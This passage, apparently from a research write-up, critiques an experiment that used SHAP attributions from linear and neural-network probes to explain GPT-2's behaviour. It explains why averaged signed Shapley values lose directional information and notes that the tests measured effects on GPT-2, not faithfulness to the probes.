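After correction for multiple tests, the correlations with size were statistically significant but those with direction were not. Neither probe used KernelSHAP. LinearExplainer gives exact marginal Shapley values for a linear model, so error from sampling coalitions can't explain the weak result for the linear probe.

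The directional result has another likely cause. The researchers averaged each feature's signed Shapley values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this gives

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background)

Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by this difference therefore loses the weight's direction. The probe's raw weights correlated with the direction of the effects at 0.41, which fits this explanation.

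Attributions for individual sentences don't have this problem. In a separate test, the researchers set features to zero in 100 sentences and considered only the active features. The attributions' average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are weak, but better than those for the averaged attributions, which were −0.31 and −0.44.

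A further test used sentences with a known change in sentiment and scored how well attribution methods identified the affected features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 when the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one sentiment word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, so the deletions usually had a measurable effect, even though SHAP did little better than chance at locating it.

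These experiments give good reason not to treat a probe's SHAP values as an explanation of GPT-2's behavior. They can't show whether the values are faithful to the probe, because the researchers measured effects on GPT-2 instead. A probe can rely heavily on a feature that GPT-2's later layers barely use, and a faithful explanation of the probe would then do badly in this test. To test faithfulness to the probe, the researchers would need to change the same features and measure the probe's output.
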